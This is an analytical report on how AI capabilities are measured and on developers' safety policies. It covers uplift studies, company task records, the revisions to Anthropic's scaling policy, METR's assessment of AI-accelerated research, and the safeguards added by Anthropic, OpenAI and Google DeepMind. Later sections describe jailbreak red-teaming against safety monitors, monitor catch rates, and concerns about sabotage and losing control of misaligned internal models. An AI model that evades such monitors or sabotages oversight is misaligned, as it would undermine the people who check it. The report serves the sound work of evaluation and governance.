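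Contests to beat a record avoid all-or-nothing results because each improvement counts. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, participants try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, and a main reason was its strong performance on a budget version of the speedrun. METR's *Notes* also describe attempts to separate the contributions of people and AI agents to the public contest, and to see whether discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and hacking have sped up. Evaluators can use these records without building new tasks, but the records depend on how many people take part and how much they spend, as well as on the models' abilities.

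### Measuring difficulty in money

Because experts are reluctant to work without AI, evaluators can let them use it and measure the total cost of the task, which is the price of their time plus the price of the AI. For example, a task that takes ten hours from an expert who charges $200 an hour, plus $500 of AI use, costs $2,500. Unlike time, cost can include several people working together, and it reflects the difference between an expert's hour and a beginner's.

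The idea is part of a wider proposal for "feature portfolios", in which evaluators would record several features of each task instead of only its length. Besides cost, these could include the calendar time that similar work takes, what a customer would pay for the result, and how much guidance people gave the AI. If models fail some two-hour tasks much more often than others, the extra features might explain why.

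The price a customer pays for a job is a poor substitute for its cost. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark used real freelance programming jobs with known prices, but the prices were only weakly related to how hard the jobs were for models. A combined cost might do better because it measures the work itself, though the proposal doesn't yet include a series of measurements to show this. A long list of features is also harder to interpret than a number of hours, and with enough features it can fit almost any past trend.

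The price of AI work also changes. If the expert in the example needs only three hours and $400 of AI use a year later, the cost falls to $1,000, although the task hasn't changed. Evaluators could keep dated sets of tasks, such as one from 2026 and one from 2027, and track each separately. The AI share of the cost can be large. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

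Cost can help evaluators rule out a dangerous capability, because attackers have budgets. If skilled people using the best model can't complete a harmless version of a dangerous act for $50,000, that is evidence that attackers with the same money and no more skill would also fail. Evaluators would still have to build the harmless version, and they would need to repeat the test because the evidence weakens as AI gets better and cheaper.

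### Timing people who have different models

*we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests timing people on tasks they do with the latest AI and comparing the results with the known or estimated times without it. Its example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, which might have taken an engineer 80 hours in 2022. If an engineer with AI now finishes in four hours, the speed-up is 20-fold. Testing each new model on fifty tasks that take about an hour each with AI would cost around $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much in specialist fields.

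The 80 hours is still a guess, like the human times for MirrorCode, and any error in it directly changes the speed-up. New measurements of how long the work takes without AI have become harder to make. In February, METR (2026) explained that its studies of software developers were probably missing the most active users of AI. Developers who expected AI to help more were less willing to risk having to work without it, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some developers also chose different kinds of tasks when they could use AI agents.

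METR's November pilot, which found a 1.8-fold speed-up from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, avoids both problems because everyone had AI and worked on the same task. Random assignment also kept keen users from choosing the newer model. The pilot's task, speeding up a training script, is more relevant to AI research than answering an exam question, but it is only one task.

Repeating the trial with each new model would produce a trend. If every generation made people 1.8 times as fast as the last one did, five generations would make them 19 times as fast. But small measurement errors would compound. If all five measurements were off by up to 20% in the same direction, the total speed-up could be anywhere from 6-fold to 47-fold.

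The task also has a ceiling, because there is a limit to how fast a script can run on a given computer. As models improve, participants might match the older group's result in minutes, making the exact speed-up hard to measure. A trial with enough people could rule out a very large jump from one model to the next, which would help a developer decide whether older safety tests still apply. But it couldn't show how far either model is from a dangerous level.

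### Records of real work

The work that staff at AI companies already give to AI agents is a large collection of tasks that nobody wrote as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's research. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The odds of success therefore doubled about every 4.6 months.

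The average combines kinds of work with very different success rates. Udinmwen gives success rates of 79% for checking on training runs and 25% for complex code that runs finished models. If these were the only two kinds of work, and the share of checking rose from 20% to 50%, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 52% even if the models did not improve. Researchers learn which tasks agents are good at, so some shift like this is likely, and it could account for part of the increase since March.

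Whether the agent worked without help also matters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI had announced in September, in an earlier report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an automated "research intern" able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The two reports are compatible because an agent can complete some long tasks while failing many shorter ones.

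In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses company records to argue that test results greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He converts scores on the Epoch index into METR time horizons and compares them with horizons he finds in data from OpenAI and Google, all at an 80% success rate. For the same models, the test-based horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure. This implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

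The ratio of 33 is the fairer comparison because it uses the same models on both sides, but the two measurements are still of different things. METR's task lengths are for a capable newcomer, who took 5 to 18 times as long as a maintainer on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, this difference alone could reduce the gap from 33-fold to between two-fold and seven-fold. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

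The standards for success differ too. METR mostly uses programs to score the work in its suite, while a researcher wants work they can use. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing solutions that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. By the maintainers' standard, an agent that passed every test would succeed about half the time, so it would have no 80% horizon.

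Some tasks in a company's records may also be impossible, or depend on information the agent doesn't have. Naam lists this among the objections he has received. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. On the success curve used earlier (β = 1), an 80% horizon of 12 minutes implies success on about 21% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks around that length. Something other than length must be causing many of the failures on short tasks.

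Naam is still right that a long horizon on tests doesn't mean a model can do a researcher's job. He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on tests would predict. Which measure a developer should use depends on the danger. Test results are probably the better guide for hacking, which gives quick feedback as most test tasks do, but the developer's own tasks are better for judging the automation of AI research.

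These records can support a rule-out for AI research because the tasks are part of the job. Agents that fail about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers give them can't yet replace those researchers. High success rates would be less conclusive. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said of similar data from Anthropic that delegating tasks isn't the same as automating a whole process. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential.

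More direct tests are currently consistent with the records. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that AI cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. METR was uncertain but thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

A company's records may not rule out a dangerous capability for long. If the odds of success keep doubling every 4.6 months, OpenAI's agents will complete 80% of two-to-four-hour tasks by about the end of August 2027. Outsiders also have to trust the company's choice of tasks and its definition of success. No developer has comparable records for attacking power stations or growing dangerous viruses, so evaluators still have to build those tasks themselves.

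## Anthropic's scaling policy and its threshold for AI research

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first large AI developer to publish a policy built on if-then commitments. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions. It first loosened the rules on testing and later gave up its unconditional promise to stop.

### The case for deciding in advance

METR, then called ARC Evals, published its argument for such policies in the same month. It wanted developers to state which capabilities they could handle safely with their current protections, and at what point they would stop until those protections improved. People who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous might still agree on what to do if a test showed that it was dangerous.

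Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, developed the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer promises in advance to keep ordinary users from easily getting that help if a model can provide it, and to delay the model if the protection isn't ready. The promise requires little of the developer while the danger is remote, so it is easier to accept than an immediate halt. It also gives the developer's safety staff a deadline.

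Karnofsky knew the tests were immature, and he wanted developers to start with rough commitments and revise them. That works only if evaluators can improve the tests at least as fast as developers improve the models.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's first scaling policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each pairing a level of capability with a set of protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on such frameworks.

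According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the original rules required full tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. They also required testing every three months to catch improvements that came after training. The safety buffer was a factor of six in effective compute.

The buffer was larger than the interval because a model could fall just short of the alarm, and its successor could have four times the effective compute by the next scheduled test. That would leave a factor of 1.5 before the dangerous level. How long that margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's policy illustrates normal growth in effective compute with a factor of nine a year, and a doubled pace with a factor of 81.

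| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow fourfold | Time to grow sixfold | Time to spare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 1.1 months |

A buffer defined in compute therefore lasts half as long when progress is twice as fast. Even at the slower rate, the whole buffer is shorter than the year or more that METR needed for its latest task suite. If evaluators waited for an alarm before starting on the next test, models would reach the dangerous level before the test was ready. To avoid this, Anthropic promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.

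### How the testing rules changed

Anthropic revised or dropped each of these promises.

| Promise in 2023 | Later change |
| --- | --- |
| Full tests at every fourfold growth in effective compute and every three months | October 2024: the three months become six. By 2026: a risk report every three to six months, plus an analysis of any significantly more capable release |
| A sixfold safety buffer | October 2024: informal estimates of how models will improve replace the number |
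| Tests for the next safety level ready in advance | March 2025: Anthropic drops the promise |
| A pause if protections aren't ready | February 2026: Anthropic promises to delay only under certain competitive conditions |

Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months because it found that testing every three months kept its teams running tests instead of improving them. Six months suited the growth rate at the time, since a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 1.8-fold in six. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 3.2-fold in six, and Anthropic would have to go back to testing every three months to keep the growth between tests at 1.8-fold. Its teams would then again have too little time to build better tests.

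Anthropic decided that the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about the size of the buffer. Barnett and Thiergart observed that the 2024 policy still implicitly depended on one. A developer that stops stating the buffer's size still has to leave enough room for models to improve before the next test, but outsiders can no longer check whether it has.

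Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance. Staff instead had to use the best available evidence to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. This change allows evaluators to replace a saturated test quickly, but a developer can also choose its evidence after seeing the results.

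In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to prepare tests in advance, because it no longer thought that dangerous capabilities arrive in distinct levels. Less than two months later it applied its ASL-3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, which is when the promise would have required the tests to be ready. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it might still not have had a working test, but it would have had to say publicly whether it did.

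### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. The most demanding measures are now recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

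Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

In the July wording, Anthropic also says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It instead asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe, and accepts that people will disagree about what counts as one.

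Anthropic's policy still includes some commitments to delay, which are in an appendix. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

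These are still if-then commitments, but each has a second condition that is harder to check than the first. To learn whether it has to delay, Anthropic needs to know what its competitors are about to build or how well they protect it, which it couldn't learn from even a perfect test of its own models.

### Asking staff instead of testing models

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one was the ability to dramatically accelerate progress.

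By the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, models had nearly saturated Anthropic's automated tests for this kind of work, so Anthropic based much of its decision on a staff survey. It would consider the lower threshold ruled out if most respondents thought the model couldn't do a junior researcher's job, and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. The respondents, who were heavy users of Claude, estimated that it multiplied their productivity by a median of two and a mean of more than three.

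Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected to the majority rule. He argued that if a quarter of the staff believed the model could do a junior researcher's job, that would be strong evidence of a real chance that it could, yet the rule would still place the model below the threshold. He agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but largely for other reasons, such as METR's time horizons and the assumption that Opus 4.5 wasn't a great leap from earlier models. He wanted Anthropic to build tasks that take a person a week or two, and to survey only staff who had used the model for longer than that. METR published results on tasks of that length a year later, when the best models could already do about a week's work.

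Anthropic's survey for Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, partly met the objection, because the company now reported that no respondent thought the model had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how Anthropic got that result. The survey asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged those five directly and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the actual question, so the accurate result was 15 people who thought it unlikely and one unknown.

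METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed any respondent hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The method was still lopsided because Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied danger. If a respondent misread the question and gave a mistakenly reassuring answer, that answer stayed in the results.

The available answers were a larger problem because "unlikely" meant any chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at 1% ticked the same box. For a capability that could set off runaway progress, 45% would be alarming. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in a percentage. It also criticized the wording of a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

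A sample of 16 is weak evidence about the rest of the company. If the respondents had been a random sample, five initial dissenters would be consistent with anywhere from 11% to 59% of all staff having disagreed. More respondents would narrow that range, but they could all share the same misjudgement. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

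In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) says it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the company's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. Evidence from public use is persuasive, but it isn't available when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

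The review was also slow compared with the pace of model releases. METR began on 6 March and published on 8 May, nine weeks later. Anthropic had announced the stronger Claude Mythos Preview in April, and METR's conclusions didn't apply to it.

### What would double the pace of progress?

METR had another objection, which was that AI could speed up research enormously without replacing researchers. If models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress might still accelerate to a dangerous degree. Anthropic's current threshold allows for this. In the July 2026 wording, the company will consider it met in either of two cases:

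- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as before, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

The second case compares the current pace with the fastest progress that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. A steady pace doesn't count, even if only AI is keeping it up. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI restores it, then AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened. Anthropic still hasn't crossed the threshold, because progress is no faster than it used to be. The company added this point in July, and said that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

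Testing a single model could settle the first case. The second depends on the trend across several models and its cause, which no task suite measures.

Staff surveys don't measure it either, because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't double progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how the two are related. Effective compute grows through both more training compute and better algorithms, and more productive researchers speed up only the improvement in algorithms.

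In Anthropic's example, normal growth is ninefold a year, with threefold from compute and threefold from algorithms. Doubling the pace means growing 81-fold in a year. If compute still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which would take three years at the normal rate. In general, if algorithms improve s times as fast as normal and growth in compute stays the same, the overall speed-up is (1 + s)/2, so a doubling needs s = 3.

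Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, in which case s is the square root of the speed-up in labour, L. The overall speed-up is then

(1 + √L) / 2

and a doubling of progress requires researchers to work nine times as fast. Applied to the productivity figures for Anthropic's staff, the formula gives the following:

| Speed-up in researchers' work | Where the figure comes from | Implied speed-up in progress |
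| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | Median answer for Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | Anthropic's figure for Mythos | 1.5 times |
| 12 times | Informal staff polls, October 2026 | 2.2 times |

By this estimate, a threefold productivity gain speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.4, so Anthropic's survey limit of three times was a cautious guard against doubled progress. But the survey answers have to be accurate, and respondents may mean different things by productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a true fourfold gain as AI being worth as much as having every employee do four hours' work in one, including meetings and thinking, and calls this very unlikely. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the gain in the value of their work at only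 1.4 to 2 times.

Records of output are less subjective but no easier to interpret. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code a day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the code was of similar quality, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

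Cotra's formula also doesn't account for researchers using up the easy ideas sooner as progress speeds up, which means they need more and more help just to keep the new pace. Allowing for this, she guesses that a doubling now takes roughly a tenfold speed-up in labour, though much more or much less is plausible.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the pace of progress is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before. METR had staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews and took no payment. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, staff numbers and AI use, but neither asked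 for nor received access to the models themselves.

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies among tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

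The estimate also depends on which models are included, and it falls to 1.4 if METR adds other developers' models. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger. This matters for the threshold because the policy compares current progress with the fastest earlier period, not an average one.

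The unreleased models, however, made a lasting change look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could attribute the rise to a single jump with Mythos. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Outside critics can therefore underestimate a company's models even when they are right that its evidence is weak.

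METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone, the same figure Lifland and colleagues reached. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) cautions that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work.

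METR quotes Anthropic as saying that it redacted most of the key evidence to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The concern is serious, since details of how to speed up AI research could help every developer do it, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word for the most important part.

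The visit lasted 78 days. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by 64% in that time, and one that doubles every seven months grows by 29%. The faster rate is close to the tenfold annual growth given in *METR Time Horizons*. METR published a week after it finished, so its findings were much more current than the biology trial's, and the work took only about half a year of one person's time. But METR could work this quickly only because Anthropic had already collected the records, which it could decline to share, so no other evaluator could have produced the same estimate from outside.

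### When did Anthropic cross the threshold?

Within three months, Anthropic and METR gave several different answers.

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
| --- | --- |
| August | Anthropic's risk report says that progress has accelerated by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Anthropic's share prospectus warns that it may notice an acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | An amended prospectus says that this has happened before, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
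| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 9 November | Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2 hasn't met the threshold, but is uncertain |
| 10 November | A second amendment says that Anthropic has met the threshold |

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sounded more definite than the private one. In the private report, the company's central estimate of the acceleration factor was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from those figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Given the uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless, and "about two" would have been a better description than "less than two".

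METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold by then. The review came out almost four months after the date it covers, or about one doubling at the recent rate. The next day, Cotra, who hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence, thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

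Anthropic's two November announcements are consistent. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that one concerned a single model, while the other concerned the company's overall pace and the models it expects to build. Relying on expectations is sensible, because by the time a trend shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is finished. But Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment. Outsiders therefore have to take the company's word, whereas they could have repeated a test.

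The consequences are also milder than the 2023 policy implied. Anthropic plans to log its critical development work and search the logs for sabotage, improve its security, and have outsiders review any heavily redacted risk report. It has to stop developing models only if one of the conditions about competitors holds.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is costly for a company that makes its money by selling access to its models. But it does less to reduce the danger behind the AI-research threshold, which comes from models that Anthropic uses internally. Barnett and Thiergart had warned in 2024 that training a misaligned model and using it inside a company could be enough to lose control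 of it.

### Why did the promises change?

Immature tests best explain the changes of 2024 and 2025. Anthropic gave that reason at the time for dropping the fixed buffer, and its later experience supports it. Models saturated the automated tests, the staff survey was weak, and METR's estimate spanned a wide range even with privileged access. A company that followed the 2023 rules to the letter would have kept running scheduled tests that no longer ruled anything out.

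They are a poor explanation for giving up the promise to pause. With a perfect test of whether AI was doubling its progress, Anthropic would have known when to stop, but it would still have worried that less careful competitors would carry on. The appendix fits this reading, because it again promises a delay in the cases where competition matters less.

But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise without any such condition, so competition alone can't explain why the promise was acceptable then and not in 2026. By 2026, Anthropic was also closer to the threshold. Karnofsky argued that if-then commitments are easy to accept because they require little of a company until the danger is near. For the same reason, a company's incentive to revise them is strongest just before they take effect. Outsiders can't tell how much that incentive influenced Anthropic, but they have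 good reason to trust an unconditional promise less if the company can rewrite it alone.

The lack of government action is closely tied to competition. Anthropic argues that independent bodies should decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough, ideally under national law. If a law required every leading developer to stop at the same point, Anthropic would have much less reason to fear pausing alone. The state and European laws that borrowed from scaling policies are a start, but Anthropic evidently doesn't think they protect the company from less careful rivals.

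Anthropic deserves credit for recording its changes in public, letting METR examine sensitive data and publish disagreements, and declaring the threshold met without waiting for proof. The release pause also shows that a company can choose to hold back on its own. Anthropic's chief executive still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He writes, however, that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

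Amodei wants legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full self-improvement by AI. Such limits would also bind competitors, so no company would have to pause alone. They would require a way to measure how fast AI is improving, but METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the analysis. The lowest estimate would mean Anthropic had hardly sped up, while the highest would put it well past its own threshold.

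## Applying safeguards when a test cannot rule out danger

Developers that can't build tests fast enough can add safeguards whenever they can't rule out danger, instead of waiting for a test to show that a model is dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made decisions this way since May 2025. The approach works fairly well for filters and monitoring, which take few enough resources to use on a suspicion, but pausing on a suspicion is much harder.

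### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below that level but had improved at harmless tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. Anthropic expected a later model to come close to that level, so it began preparing the protections before it knew any model needed them.

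Opus 4 was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 at some of those tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for the protections, but it didn't conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it kept testing after the release. It also observed that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. Developers are therefore most likely to lack an answer for models near a threshold, where they need it most.

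The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less, and Anthropic released it with only the older protections. For Opus 4, Anthropic still had to check that the model didn't need even stronger safeguards, because its *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires this check when a developer moves a model up to ASL-3. Acting early therefore meant that evaluators had to rule out the need for the next level of safeguards, which requires harder tests.

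The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are separate language models that scan users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, phrasings that reliably get past a model's restrictions. It added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security.

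Anthropic expected the classifiers to add only a moderate amount of computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier version needed 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real requests, or about one in 260. The added computation and the refusals limited its practical use, and the paper presents a replacement that needs much less computation. The percentage of added computation also depends on the model being guarded. If the same classifiers guarded a model that needed five times as much computation to run, 23% would become less than 5%.

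Anthropic can remove the protections if later tests show that Opus 4 never needed them. In that case, the protections would have used some computing power and annoyed some users unnecessarily, but nobody can undo an attack that a missing safeguard allowed.

### OpenAI's High rating for biology

OpenAI rates a model as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run code, but acknowledged in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition.

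On virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models, which already beat the human average. It had the best score yet on a test of fixing laboratory protocols but still scored below the median expert. SecureBio also tested it on ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

OpenAI also gave people without a biology background one-hour quizzes on producing two biological agents. On one quiz, the average score was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with ChatGPT agent and 37.8% without it. These results make a large effect on quiz scores unlikely, but OpenAI designed the study to detect only large effects. OpenAI also believes a real attacker would need to question the model for weeks or months, so a one-hour quiz is weak evidence about the danger.

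OpenAI based the High rating on several small improvements rather than a single result. Earlier models were already close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that these improvements could together carry a model across it. This avoids the common mistake of comparing each model only with the one before, which could let a developer pass a threshold without ever seeing a large step. Fortune (2025) quotes a member of the company's staff who thought releasing the agent without the safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, recommends the decision as an example to other developers.

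### OpenAI's High rating for hacking

OpenAI had a clearer rule for hacking. It studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a test for each skill. Because a dangerous model would need all three, a model that failed any one test could not be High. GPT-5.2-Codex failed the consistency test. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model to pass all three.

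OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains why passing its cybersecurity tests doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. The competition puzzles have scripted solutions, the second test covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have little defence. OpenAI therefore wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model reaches the High level. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more certain when he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

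GPT-5.3-Codex did clearly better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the simulated networks, solving 12 of 15 scenarios compared with eight. On the consistency test, they scored 90% and 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the two models were only about three successes apart. If the pass mark lay between their scores, one could easily have passed and the other failed by chance, which is a good reason to interpret a narrow failure cautiously as well.

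In November 2025, OpenAI predicted that its models would cross the threshold "in the near future", and it released GPT-5.3-Codex less than three months later. OpenAI says the safeguards took months of intensive work. A developer that waits for a test result before starting on safeguards may therefore have to hold back a finished model.

### How much the safeguards cost and how well they work

For both High ratings, OpenAI built a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier flags conversations about the dangerous subject, and a slower reasoning model decides whether to block them. OpenAI tested the second stage on difficult examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed.

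| Monitor | Share of dangerous examples caught | Share of flags that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology (ChatGPT agent) | 84% | 65% |
| Hacking, users' prompts | 78% | 37% |
| Hacking, model's responses | 89% | 24% |

OpenAI chose these examples because they were hard, so they don't show how often the monitors err in ordinary use. They do show why caution restricts more acceptable use in hacking, where about three quarters of the flagged responses were not dangerous enough to block. Much of this burden falls on security specialists, because their legitimate work resembles an attack. OpenAI lets them verify their identity to keep access to the more sensitive features.

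Testing the safeguards was expensive, though not by industry standards. People hired to attack the hacking monitor spent 3,526 hours doing so. At $350 an hour, the top rate METR offers experts, that work would cost about $1.2 million, less than the cost of the 153-person biology trial.

Testers found six universal jailbreaks for OpenAI's model. The UK AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. It worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI released the model anyway because it expected to detect and ban people who used such methods and to fix the weaknesses it knew about. The safeguards made misuse harder but not impossible, so OpenAI still needed to know how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed.

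### Google DeepMind's early alerts

Google DeepMind defines a critical capability level as the point at which a model could contribute to severe harm if it had no safeguards. It also sets a lower alert threshold, chosen so that a model below it at one assessment should not reach the critical level before the next. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company investigates more closely and plans a response. If the company still can't rule out that the model has reached the critical level, it applies safeguards as if it had.

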